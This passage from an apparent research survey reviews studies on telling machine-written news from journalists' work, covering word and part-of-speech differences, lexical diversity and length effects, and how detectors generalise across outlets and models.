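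Gude and colleagues also found that the newer models used more adjectives, ordinary nouns and participial clauses such as "killing all on board" than the journalists did, while the base models had used fewer of all three. The journalists used more proper names and more reporting verbs such as "said". The researchers suspect that training to avoid false statements discourages models from giving names, dates and figures. They saw this most clearly in GPT-4o, which wrote very few quotations. It also wrote very few em dashes, although many readers take them as a sign of a chatbot.

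A similar difference in nouns appears outside the news. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared essays and encyclopedia entries by people with ones by ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT used more nouns and more adjectives before nouns, and fewer adverbs, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. Base models had used fewer nouns and adjectives and more pronouns than people did.

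### Said

The single word that best separates machine-generated from human-written news may be "said". Ayoobi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and three smaller chat models rework 3,000 articles from outlets including Reuters, CNN and the Guardian by rephrasing each article, continuing its first third or expanding a summary of it. They then scored each word by how much it reduced uncertainty about whether a human or a model wrote the text. "Said" ranked first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and method. For GPT-3.5, checking only for "said" gave over 85% accuracy, because the model almost never used it. "Told" was similarly rare. The models overused "significant", "ongoing" and "conclusion".

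Gude and colleagues' result for GPT-4o suggests that OpenAI's models continued to use "said" less often than journalists do into at least the next generation. News consists largely of reporting what people said, and newsroom style prefers "said" to alternatives like "emphasised". Models probably use the word less because they have few quotations to report. A user could remove much of this difference by supplying quotations and asking the model to use "said".

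The rest of Ayoobi and colleagues' list is less reliable. They note that many of the words that best distinguish human from machine news are stopwords, nearly all of them more common in human news, and advise developers to keep them. But their score uses raw counts, not rates per word, so if a model writes shorter articles than the journalists, nearly every common word will seem to be a sign of a human author. That seems to have happened when the smaller Llama 2 rephrased articles. Its counts of "the", "of", "to", "in" and "and" were 50% to 62% of the human counts, as they would be if its articles were a little over half as long. Its count of "said" was 8% of the human count, which length cannot explain.

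They also ranked pairs of part-of-speech tags and found them less accurate than words. Nearly all the pairs that distinguished the two kinds of news were more common in human news, again perhaps because of length. The exception was a possessive marker followed by a noun, as in "the council's plan", which all the models used more than journalists did. Since shorter articles would tend to contain fewer of these pairs, this is one of the more trustworthy findings on their list. Text that the models had only rephrased was the hardest to identify, which is consistent with the 2026 study *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*.

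### 150 articles by Gemini and 150 by journalists

Van Hieu Tran and colleagues compared full human and machine-generated articles in *Distinguishing Human Journalists from Artificial Storytellers Through Stylistic Fingerprints* (2024). They took 30 articles by each of five well-known journalists, including the New York Times columnists Thomas Friedman and Nicholas Kristof. A program extracted topic keywords from each article, and Google's Gemini wrote a new article from those keywords.

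| Feature (average) | Journalists | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 22.8 | 19.3 |
| Longest minus shortest sentence, in words | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Variation in sentence length, relative to the average | 57% | 41% |
| Variation in paragraph length, relative to the average | 44% | 27% |
| Verbs, share of words | 16% | 13% |
| Nouns per verb | 1.72 | 2.32 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.45 | 0.53 |

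A random forest using 17 such features reached 98.3% accuracy, and it did equally well with only five: the range of sentence lengths, two measures of paragraph variation, the share of verbs and a measure of grammatical complexity. The test set was 60 of the 300 articles, so the classifier got one wrong. The same five journalists presumably appear in both the training and test sets, and Zamaraeva and colleagues' results suggest that individual journalists have very distinct habits, so the classifier may have learned to recognise these five people. Two of them write opinion columns, while Gemini wrote news, so differences in genre may also have helped the classifier.

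Charles Darwin University's press article, *Is this AI or a journalist?*, reports that Gemini uses more nouns than verbs. The journalists do too, at 1.72 nouns per verb, but Gemini's ratio is higher, which agrees with the results for ChatGPT and for the newer models on Times leads. The paper's own discussion wrongly reverses the direction of this ratio.

Gemini wrote shorter sentences than the journalists, whereas the instruction-tuned models in Gude and colleagues' study wrote longer ones, so average sentence length is an unreliable feature even within one kind of model. Variation in sentence length is much more consistent, because the journalists varied more in each case. Base models wrote few very long sentences, the newer models wrote almost no short ones, and Gemini's lengths stayed closer to their average. This variation is better measured relative to the average than by the range,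 which can only grow as an article gets longer.

None of these news comparisons includes a model released after 2024. Word and part-of-speech counts changed between base models and GPT-4o, so they may have changed again in the leading models at the end of 2026, which are several generations newer.

### The stopword ratio has no fixed direction

Several of the part-of-speech tags that differ between humans and models consist mainly of stopwords, so the stopword ratio should differ too. A rough substitute for that ratio is the combined share of prepositions, determiners, pronouns, auxiliaries, conjunctions and particles (such as the "to" in "to close"). In Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' data, this share is 36.0% for journalists and between 38.6% and 39.8% for the six base models, so by this count machine news has a higher proportion of stopwords than human news.

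Chatbots seem to use fewer function words. In Dentella and colleagues' essays and encyclopedia entries, ChatGPT used most function words less often than people did, with "and" the clear exception. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that human research writing also contains more stopwords than versions paraphrased by a language model. Both results come from other genres. For news, the only support is Ayoobi and colleagues' list, which has a problem with length.

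A detector trained on many kinds of generator can learn to treat the same feature as a sign of machine writing in some texts and of human writing in others. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with a web page that shows users which features influenced each verdict. It applies boosted trees to 22 features: 15 counts of style and readability, six measures of how predictable the sentences are, and the score of a neural detector. It was trained on about 40,000 English texts from RAID, a public benchmark that covers several genres and 11 generators. The stopword ratio was among its strongest style features.

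| Stopword ratio | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.054 | Strongly towards machine |
| 0.054 to 0.39 | Usually towards human |
| 0.39 to 0.44 | Mixed |
| Above about 0.44 | Towards machine, most strongly from 0.49 to 0.56 |

A logistic regression with one weight for the stopword ratio could not represent this pattern, because a higher ratio always moves its prediction toward the same class. Boosted trees can, because they split the ratio's range at several points.

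The lowest band almost certainly has nothing to do with style, because ordinary English cannot be written with only 5% stopwords. The sentence about the city council and its libraries had 22.7%, even with the capital letter miscounted. A third of the training texts were machine-written and then altered to fool detectors, and RAID's alterations include replacing letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. A program searching for "the" will miss it if the "e" is Cyrillic. The benchmark contains no altered human texts, so a near-absence of stopwords would perfectly identify machine text in this collection but would be meaningless in a newsroom. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that results on the altered texts may partly reflect such artefacts.

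The highest band may come from base models, which RAID includes alongside chatbots, though the researchers did not test this. They warn that the cut-points come from one dataset and may not transfer to other text. The cut-points also depend on the stopword list. Switching from NLTK's list to Snowball's moved the library sentence's ratio by 4.5 points, nearly the width of the "mixed" band. The most telling word in news, "said", does not count towards the ratio on Snowball's list.

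### Whether machine vocabulary is now richer than human vocabulary

In 2023 the base models used a less varied vocabulary than journalists on both of Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' measures. Some later results on instruction-tuned models show the reverse. In the Charles Darwin study, Gemini's type-token ratio was 0.53, against 0.45 for the journalists. In NotAI.AI, a type-token ratio above about 0.56 counts as evidence of a machine author, and one above 0.76 as very strong evidence. Most of the evidence, however, indicates that chatbots' vocabulary is not more varied than journalists'.

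The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found that nearly all the studies it covered report lower lexical diversity in machine text than in human text. Only two found higher diversity, and one of those also found less variety in the machine text's function words.

Text length explains much of the apparent reversal. Both results above use the plain type-token ratio, which falls as a text grows. The Charles Darwin paper wrongly describes the ratio as a measure that works regardless of length. The journalists' articles averaged 1,664 words. If vocabulary grows with the square root of length, as a rule of thumb holds, cutting those articles to about 1,200 words would raise their ratio from 0.45 to 0.53. Gemini's articles differed in length from the journalists', and if they were about 30% shorter, length could account for the whole gap.

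Length may well also explain the difference in type-token ratio in NotAI.AI. Its cut-points count texts under about 171 tokens as evidence of a machine and texts over about 484 as strong evidence of a human. Human texts thus tend to be the longest in the collection, which would lower their type-token ratio whatever their style. Neither study repeated its comparison on samples of equal length, which would be an easy way to find out whether length explains the difference.

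Zamaraeva and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can reverse the result on the same text. In equal samples, they found 5,300 to 6,200 dictionary entries that the journalists used and a given model did not, and 2,000 to 2,750 that the model used and the journalists did not. By that measure, journalists have the richer vocabulary. But when they pooled all six models, 2,398 entries appeared only in the models' text and 1,721 only in the journalists'.

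They also measured diversity with the Shannon index, which ecologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Diversity here is Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of tokens that belong to type i. A text that used four types equally would score 1.39, and one that used a single type would score 0. For syntactic constructions, New York Times journalists scored 3.34 and the models between 3.22 and 3.28. For lexical types, which are grammatical kinds of word, the journalists scored 4.73 and five of the six models scored higher, up to 4.88. The base models used fewer different words but spread them more evenly over lexical types, so they could be called either more or less lexically diverse than the journalists, depending on the measure.

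Instruction tuning appears to make text less varied. Gude and colleagues applied the same index to the newer models and found less diversity in both constructions and lexical types than in either the base models or the journalists. The base models had used more diverse lexical types than the journalists, while the newer models used less diverse ones, a shift opposite to the one the type-token ratios suggest. Gude and colleagues cite earlier work that found narrower output after models were trained on human ratings of their answers. Their own comparison does not isolate the cause, because the prompt and the age of the models changed along with the tuning. Isolating it would require comparing a base model with its own tuned version when both write from the same leads.

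Settings that a user can change may also matter. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues generated their text with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a word less probable once the model has used it, and Gude and colleagues used a penalty of 1.05. Such a penalty directly raises lexical diversity, so part of the drop that Gude and colleagues found could come from their weaker penalty. RAID also includes machine text generated with a penalty, which would raise its type-token ratios. None of these studies measured how much the setting contributes.

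Genre has had the least direct testing. NotAI.AI's texts come from several genres and the Times leads from one, so a difference between the two studies could reflect either the models or the kind of writing. Dentella and colleagues found that people's use of function words changed much more between an essay and an encyclopedia entry than ChatGPT's did. The size of the gap between human and machine text, and sometimes its direction, therefore depends on which genre of human writing a researcher chooses. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) more usefully compares features across both domains and models.

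## Whether detectors work on models and outlets they were not trained on

The differences between machine and human news in auxiliary use, sentence length and stopword ratio can reverse from one generation of models to the next. A detector's accuracy on articles like those in its training set therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on articles from a new chatbot or another newspaper. Sceptics also worry that a detector may not have learned to recognise machine writing at all. Its human training articles come from particular websites and its machine articles from particular models and prompts, so it can use any difference between the two sets to tell them apart, whether that difference comes from the writer, the topic or the software that saved the files.

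Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied 1,882 Russian documents. A classifier that received only a label for each document's source, and none of its text, reached a median AUROC of 1.0000 because the human and machine documents came from different sources. Formatting also affected detectors' verdicts. In one case, removing the emphasis markers left the wording unchanged but altered which lines the software treated as headings. Every detector that could process the document then switched from a confident machine verdict to a human one.

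Ordinary features of news can also mislead a detector. In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024), Doughman and colleagues tested a logistic regression on the word ranks that GLTR uses. When texts exceeded a certain share of names or a certain sentence length, it labelled all the human texts and nearly all the machine texts as machine-written. An agency report with a name in every sentence could exceed that share.

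Some studies that claim to check for this problem do not. *From Perceptions To Evidence*, the Turkish study, describes an "external validation" on 300 news items per year from 2023 to 2026. The items came from the same outlets as before, and nobody knew which ones ChatGPT had revised. The researchers relied on the detector's high confidence, but a detector can have high confidence in a wrong answer.

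### Leaving a generator or a kind of text out of training

A better check is to leave a generator or a kind of text out of training and then test on it. Leaving out a generator shows whether the detector can recognise text from a new model. Leaving out a kind of text, such as news, shows whether it depends on patterns specific to the other kinds. Leaving out both comes closest to what a newspaper faces when a new chatbot appears. Researchers usually repeat the test with each generator or kind of text left out in turn, then average the scores.

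*MAGE* (2023), a benchmark by Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues, ran a series of increasingly difficult tests of this kind on human texts from ten collections and the output of 27 models. The best detector was Longformer, a neural network similar to RoBERTa that can process longer texts. When one family of models was left out of training, its AUROC was 0.95. When one kind of text was left out, its AUROC was still 0.93, but at the usual cut-off it correctly identified 99% of the machine texts and mislabelled 62% of the human ones. Adjusting the cut-off with a sample of just 0.1% of the new material largely fixed this.

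FastText did worse, with an AUROC of 0.83 on a mixture of familiar texts and models and 0.72 on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers also found that the differences between the linguistic statistics of human and machine writing shrank as they mixed in more kinds of text and more models.

### 284 features and 30 models

The most thorough test of countable features is *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026), which updates that benchmark. It adds three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2, for a total of 30 in seven families. It keeps only machine texts in which a model continued the first 30 words of a human text. Two of the ten kinds of text are news, BBC articles (XSum) and short items from a technology newsletter (TLDR). The others include restaurant reviews, Reddit arguments, short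 stories and scientific abstracts.

The researchers computed 284 features for each text, in 11 groups. Eighteen features cover part-of-speech tags, giving the share of each tag and the number of different tags divided by the number of tokens. Three measure lexical diversity, which the researchers call lexical richness. The larger groups count grammatical links between words, markers such as tense and person, and words that people have rated for emotion or for qualities such as concreteness. The researchers did not include a stopword ratio. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features as logistic regression does but chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes.

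In the hardest general test, the detectors were trained on the full training set and then tested on four new kinds of text: CNN news, film reviews, medical answers and dialogues. The machine versions came from GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and the training set included no text from either model.

| Detector | Macro F1, familiar texts | AUROC, familiar texts | Macro F1, new texts and models | AUROC, new texts and models |
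|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 features | 0.832 | 0.969 | 0.811 | 0.883 |
| Longformer | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.892 |
| FastText | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.605 | 0.634 |
| Word ranks (GLTR) | 0.458 | 0.729 | 0.498 | 0.624 |

Longformer did better on familiar texts, while the features had a higher macro F1 on new ones. But Longformer still ranked the new texts slightly better than the features did, as measured by AUROC. Its labels were worse because its cut-off no longer fitted, as happened to RoBERTa in Baidya and colleagues' benchmark of detector families. El Attar and colleagues report Longformer's results at the default cut-off, without the adjustment used in the original benchmark. The features' advantage here is therefore that their old cut-off still worked fairly well. This would help an editor with no labelled examples from a new source, but one who could collect a few hundred could use them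 to adjust Longformer's cut-off and would have little reason to prefer the features.

The comparison with FastText is more favourable to the 284 grammar and style features, which lost two points on the new texts while FastText lost 14. FastText counts particular words and pairs of words, which depend heavily on the subject.

### News from CNN, the BBC and a newsletter

The average of 0.811 hides very large differences between the four new kinds of text.

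| New kind of text | Macro F1, GPT-4 | Macro F1, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Medical answers | 0.885 | 0.806 |
| Dialogues | 0.488 | 0.443 |

The study's best result is on news, even though the detector was not trained on the outlet or on either of the two generators. The news score held up on the newer model, while the scores for reviews and medical answers fell by eight or nine points. However, the benchmark used only 200 human texts of each kind, so a score of 0.993 corresponds to about three mistakes in 400 articles. The detector was also trained on BBC articles and newsletter items, so its training data included news, though none from CNN.

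El Attar and colleagues tested that harder case on the two news collections in the main benchmark. On BBC articles, a detector trained on BBC articles had a macro F1 of 0.945, and one trained on the nine other kinds of text scored 0.910. For the newsletter, the same change in training lowered the score from 0.916 to 0.713. The other news collection stayed in the training set each time, so neither test shows how a detector performs when it has trained on no news.

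Length is a likely reason for the newsletter's drop. The newsletter is one of four collections that differ from the rest mainly in measures of size, such as the number of tokens and syllables, and three of those four had the largest drops. Items of a few sentences will not fit the pattern of human text that a detector has learned from long BBC articles, and many newspapers publish both long articles and short items.

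### Leaving out a whole model family

Leaving a family of models out of training lowered the average macro F1 from 0.741 to 0.624, while testing on a new kind of text lowered the average from 0.903 to 0.800. The separate results suggest that the lower scores for unseen models have an explanation other than unseen models being a much bigger problem than new kinds of text.

| Family | Models in it | Macro F1, family in training | Macro F1, family left out |
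|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9 | 0.913 | 0.715 |
| LLaMA | 6 | 0.786 | 0.692 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.555 | 0.610 |
| BigScience | 3 | 0.656 | 0.594 |
| GLM | 2 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| EleutherAI | 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 |

The scores in the last column rise with the number of models in the family, without exception. A family with few models supplies few machine texts, and macro F1 falls when one class is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. With 1,000 texts of each class, its macro F1 is 0.85. With 1,000 human texts and 100 machine texts, the same detector's macro F1 is 0.67. If each of these tests combined all the human texts with one family's output, much of the variation between families comes from this imbalance.

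AUROC, which does not depend on how common each class is, fell only from 0.985 to 0.957 on average, though the share of wrongly ranked pairs nearly tripled, from 1.5% to 4.3%. The detectors labelled only 73% of texts correctly on average. Since they still ranked texts so well, the low accuracy reflects a badly placed cut-off more than a failure to recognise new models.

El Attar and colleagues also left out one kind of text and one model family from training at the same time, for all 70 combinations. Macro F1 averaged 0.602 and AUROC 0.951. BBC news was among the easier kinds of text, with a macro F1 of 0.744, and the newsletter was among the hardest, at 0.485. The rarity of machine texts affects these scores too, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of text than for judging how well a detector would do in practice.

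### What part-of-speech counts add

El Attar and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which features mattered, removing one group at a time, retraining the classifier and measuring the loss.

| Group removed | Features removed | Macro F1, familiar texts | Macro F1, new texts and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Lexical diversity | 3 | 0.689 | 0.575 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 18 | 0.821 | 0.799 |
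| Compressibility and entropy | 2 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Grammatical links | 47 | 0.830 | 0.824 |
| Ratings of words, such as concreteness | 77 | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| Markers such as tense and person | 58 | 0.831 | 0.840 |

Removing the 18 part-of-speech features lowered performance by 1.1 points on familiar texts and 1.2 on new ones. Removing the three lexical diversity features lowered it by 14.3 and 23.6 points. When BBC news was the unseen kind of text, performance fell by 2.2 points without the part-of-speech features and by 27.8 without the lexical diversity features. For the newsletter, the drops were 0.5 and 10.4 points.

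Part-of-speech tags help a little but consistently. In the appendix to El Attar and colleagues' paper, removing the tags lowered the score for all seven unseen model families, by 1.0 to 1.9 points, and for nine of the ten unseen kinds of text. The paper nevertheless describes lexical diversity as the only group whose removal consistently hurt detection of unseen model families.

An ablation of this kind also understates what part-of-speech tags can do alone, because it measures only what a group of features adds to the others, which repeat much of the same information. A classifier that loses the share of auxiliaries, for example, can still use the number of grammatical links between auxiliaries and their verbs. The groups also overlap in what they measure. One of the three "lexical diversity" features is lexical density, the share of tokens that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. It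 is therefore a sum of four part-of-speech shares, and close to the opposite of a stopword ratio. El Attar and colleagues removed the three features together, so their figures do not show how much of the 23.6 points is due to lexical density.

They ran the reverse test for lexical diversity, removing the other ten feature groups one after another until only its three features remained. Those three scored 0.780 on familiar texts, about five points below the full set, and 0.894 on the new texts, eight points above it. So the other 281 features helped the detector on texts like its training set and hurt it on the new ones. They did not train a classifier on the 18 part-of-speech features alone, so the results don't directly show whether tag shares are enough.

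### How extra features can make a detector worse

If a new kind of text has a different average value for a feature, a linear classifier's scores for all such texts move, whoever wrote them. When the average of feature i shifts by δᵢ and its weight is wᵢ, the scores move by

Σ wᵢδᵢ

In an invented example, present-tense verbs are slightly more common in the machine-written half of the training set, so the classifier adds 0.3 to a text's score for each standard deviation above the training average. Dialogues use so many present-tense verbs that they are five standard deviations above that average, which adds 1.5 points to their scores. A human-written dialogue that would have scored −1, and counted as human, now scores +0.5 and counts as machine-written. This problem doesn't show up in the training set, because the weight is useful there.

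With hundreds of features, some of these shifts cancel out, but one of them is also more likely to be large. This would explain why detection worked so badly on dialogues with the full set, and why removing tense and person markers improved it. A small set of features that behave alike everywhere avoids the problem but scores a few points lower on familiar texts. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes a similar remedy for neural detectors. Borile and Abrate improved detection of unfamiliar text by suppressing the units that responded to misleading cues.

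### Whether lexical diversity is really text length

Lexical diversity would be a valuable signal if it worked for all models and kinds of text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* cites research on automated essay grading in which measures of lexical diversity and readability carried over well from one essay question to another, though grading essays is a different task from detecting machine writing. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared texts by 240 people with texts by four ChatGPT models on six measures. All the models differed from the people on every measure, and the two newest, o4 mini and GPT-4.5, differed most, which suggests that the gap between machine and human vocabulary is not closing as models improve.

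El Attar and colleagues' main measure, the plain type-token ratio, is a problem because it falls as a text gets longer, and they did not match human and machine texts for length. In the BBC news examples in their appendix, the human articles are about six times as long as the machine ones.

| Example | Tokens | Type-token ratio | Ratio if cut to the machine text's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee United match report, BBC | 978 | 0.276 | about 0.68 |
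| Same opening, continued by LLaMA 13B | 160 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Wigan match report, BBC | 1,191 | 0.292 | about 0.73 |
| Same opening, continued by an OpenAI model | 190 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

The machine texts seem to have a far richer vocabulary, the opposite of what Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found after correcting for length. The last column makes a rough correction, using the rule of thumb that vocabulary grows with the square root of length. After this correction, the first pair is level and the journalist has the richer vocabulary in the second. The researchers chose these two examples for their contrast, so the examples cannot show whether this holds for the whole collection, but they show that the feature can separate human from machine news just because the machine texts are shorter.

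Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the score still collapsed when El Attar and colleagues removed lexical diversity but kept the number of tokens as a feature. A classifier needs the type-token ratio as well as the length to judge, in effect, whether a text's vocabulary is rich for its length, which is a matter of style.

The second of the three features has a different problem. It counts the words in an article that appear nowhere else in the collection being tested, so its value depends on the other articles. In the CNN test, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 wrote their own versions of each reporter's story. A name that appears in two versions no longer counts as unique, but a detail that only the reporter had still does. The collection is also much smaller than the training set. More words are unique in a small collection, which shifts every text's score in the same direction, and part of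 the good result at the old cut-off may come from this shift. A newsroom with a single suspicious article would have no collection to compare it with.

Kirichenko cites work showing that MTLD, the measure of lexical diversity that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used, was the only one of several indices that did not depend on text length. Another way to limit the effect of length is to average the type-token ratio over a fixed-size window that moves through the text. Kirichenko also reports a 2025 study by Fredrick and Craven in which machine text was more lexically diverse than the writing of some groups of people and less diverse than that of others. If that holds for news, a cut-off based on one newspaper's reporters might not work for another's.

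### Explaining failures with 80 features

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained neural detectors, recorded where these failed, and looked for differences in style that might explain the failures. Their 12,000 human texts are scientific abstracts, news from CNN and the Daily Mail, Amazon reviews and answers to questions. Seven models wrote a counterpart to each text under six kinds of prompt, bringing the total to 516,000 texts. The prompts gave the length of the human text, and the researchers removed headings, bullet points and phrases like "Certainly!" that would identify a text as a chatbot's.

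They fine-tuned two networks, versions of RoBERTa and of a similar model called DeBERTa, separately on each combination of model, prompt and kind of text. On news like that in training, accuracy was usually above 99%. On other material it depended on what had changed:

- **New kind of text.** Detectors that had trained on abstracts got as little as 57% right on news, close to guessing. Training on reviews or answers to questions worked better.
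- **New model.** Detectors trained on the output of Qwen or Solar models did poorly on Llama's. Most other pairs of models transferred well.
- **New prompt.** The hardest prompt gave the model three human texts as examples, and accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% on average. The other prompts mattered little.

Detectors scored only 79% and 78% on news articles that Llama 3.3 wrote after seeing three human-written ones, even when trained on the same kind of articles. Under the same prompt, detectors for the other six models scored at least 96%.

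To explain the drops, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features, including tag shares, tenses, pronouns and sentence lengths. For each feature, they subtracted the gap between human and machine texts in the test material from the gap in the training material. They then correlated the result with the detector's accuracy. In transfer between models, the share of past-tense verbs had the strongest correlation for DeBERTa, at 0.416. For RoBERTa, the pronoun "it" had the strongest correlation, at 0.385, compared with 0.324 for past-tense verbs.

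A correlation of 0.416 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy, but it does not show that past-tense verbs caused any of it. The study tested only seven models, three of them versions of Qwen, so any trait that sets Llama apart from the others will tend to correlate with failures on Llama. Xia and colleagues say that only a controlled intervention could show a cause. For example, an experiment could change the tense of some verbs in the test articles, keep everything else the same, and measure whether accuracy changes.

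Their measure finds only features that go with easier transfer in one direction than in the other. The shift from Llama to Qwen is the shift from Qwen to Llama with the sign reversed, so if a detector did equally badly in both directions, the two results would cancel out and the correlation would be zero, however much the feature mattered.

For transfer between kinds of text, the most relevant case for a newspaper, no feature remained significant after correction for the number of features tested. Passive voice, which is more common in abstracts, had the strongest correlation, at 0.296 for DeBERTa. Four kinds of text and seven models give only 112 combinations of training and test material, so a feature needed a correlation of about 0.32 to pass the stricter correction, and passive voice narrowly missed it. The result fits Xia and colleagues' view that many differences act together, but a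 larger study might still find individual features that matter.

### Prompts and the choice of training models

El Attar and colleagues ran a small experiment on prompts, using posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In the benchmark, models had continued the opening of a human comment, while in a second collection, GPT, Llama and Mistral models had replied directly to the post, as chatbots do.

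| Trained on continuations by | Tested on direct replies by | AUROC | Machine replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | GPT, Llama and Mistral | 0.553 | 26% |
| OpenAI and LLaMA models only | GPT and Llama | 0.912 | 90% |

The detector did far better when trained on less text from more relevant models. Most of the 30 models are base models or small early ones, and several differences between human and machine writing reverse between base models and chatbots. A detector trained mainly on base models may therefore have learned the wrong signs for chatbots. El Attar and colleagues conclude that matching the models matters more than matching the prompt. The test also changed slightly, since the second row leaves out Mistral, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

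Kirichenko cites a 2026 study by Vera-Jimenez and colleagues in which interpretable features kept an AUROC between 0.988 and 1.000 on news when the prompt changed. Of the three changes, a new prompt seems to harm detection least, unless it includes human articles to imitate.

### Two benchmarks that reward different cues

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, make the sceptics' case using count-based detectors. They chose 30 of 38 features, including a stopword count and several measures of part-of-speech variety, and trained four kinds of classifier on each of two contest collections. One collection came from PAN 2025, the contest StylOch was entered in. The other came from a contest at the 2025 COLING conference and covers more kinds of text and more generators. They report F1 for the machine class alone, on a scale from 0 to 100.

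| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Boosted trees | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Calling every text machine-written | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

The last row, calculated from the share of machine texts in each collection, gives the score of a program that always answers "machine". In the last column, the detectors trained on the more varied COLING collection barely beat that program, although Pudasaini and colleagues read the column as a sign that such training gives more robust detectors. The best COLING detector also answered "machine" too often on its own collection. In a sample of 10,000 texts, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, or 74%. The counts from that sample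 give a macro F1 of only about 0.60.

They then used Shapley values to see which features the detectors relied on. On PAN, the diversity of part-of-speech tags mattered most. On COLING, the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses mattered most. The typical human text that the COLING detector recognised had 17 paragraphs and the typical machine text had one, so a human text in a single paragraph looked machine-made to it. Paragraph breaks depend heavily on how someone collected and saved the texts. Many of the mistakes were also on very short texts, some only 14 or 34 words long.

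Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that their detectors learned traits of the collections they were trained on instead of signs of machine authorship. But their averages for tag diversity suggest a simpler problem, that this feature was computed differently on the two collections. They define tag diversity as the Shannon entropy of the tag distribution, which with 17 tags cannot exceed 2.83, or 4.09 with base-2 logarithms. The average for human texts is 2.3 on PAN but 12.0 on COLING. The COLING figure is impossible under the definition and looks more like a count of the different tags in a text. If so, the detectors trained on PAN received values about five times too large for their most important feature when tested on COLING, and some of their failure there has nothing to do with style.

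A third collection included Reuters news, with machine versions written by GPT-3.5 and Claude. The support vector machine trained on PAN scored only 55.8 there. An average of all four classifiers scored 96.9 when trained on PAN and 91.0 when trained on COLING. The average used the same features as its members, so the counts contained the information needed to detect machine-written Reuters stories, even though a single classifier could miss it.

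On texts from newer models, the PAN detector missed 23% of those by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The COLING detector missed 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's texts and about 3% of those by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. These tests included no human texts, so they don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flags three-quarters of human writing should miss very few machine texts.

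### A test that would settle the question for news

El Attar and colleagues' result on CNN articles comes closest to what an editor needs to know, because the detector had not been trained on the outlet or the generators. But the test used only 200 human articles, did not control for length, and relied on a feature that an editor cannot compute for a single story. A decisive test would change only the outlet and the generator. It would stay within one genre because, according to Gude and colleagues, genre can affect grammar more than the individual writer does, so mixing genres makes it hard to attribute a difference to the generator.

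The test would run as follows:

1. Collect articles from many outlets, including agencies, local papers and sites with short items, and leave several outlets and several current chatbots entirely out of training.
2. Give each chatbot the facts and quotations from the reporter's story, ask for the same length, and cut both versions to the same number of tokens. Keep all versions of a story together, in training or in testing.
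3. Choose the cut-off on the training outlets so that the detector flags 1% of their human articles, then leave it alone.
4. Train separate detectors on tag shares, on the stopword ratio, on a length-corrected measure of lexical diversity, on all three together and on the raw text.

Articles published before ChatGPT's release are the safest human-written samples, because no chatbot can have written them. But the models may have seen these articles in training and could reproduce phrases from them, so researchers would also need some recent articles whose reporters can vouch for how they wrote them.

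The number of human articles in a test matters more than the total number of articles. Even if a detector flags none of 300 human articles from an outlet, that only just rules out a false positive rate above 1%, because a detector with exactly that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time. With 2,000 human articles per outlet, the standard error of a 1% rate is about 0.2 points, which is small enough to show whether one newspaper's reporters are flagged twice as often as another's.

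A detector based on simple counts would pass the test if its false positive rate stayed near 1% at each new outlet and it still caught most articles by the new chatbots. If the rate stayed low only for the detector trained on raw text, there would be no case for newsrooms to rely on counts alone. If every detector's rate varied widely between outlets, each newspaper would have to set a cut-off on its own reporters' work before using any of them.

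## Edited copy and the use of detectors on real newspapers

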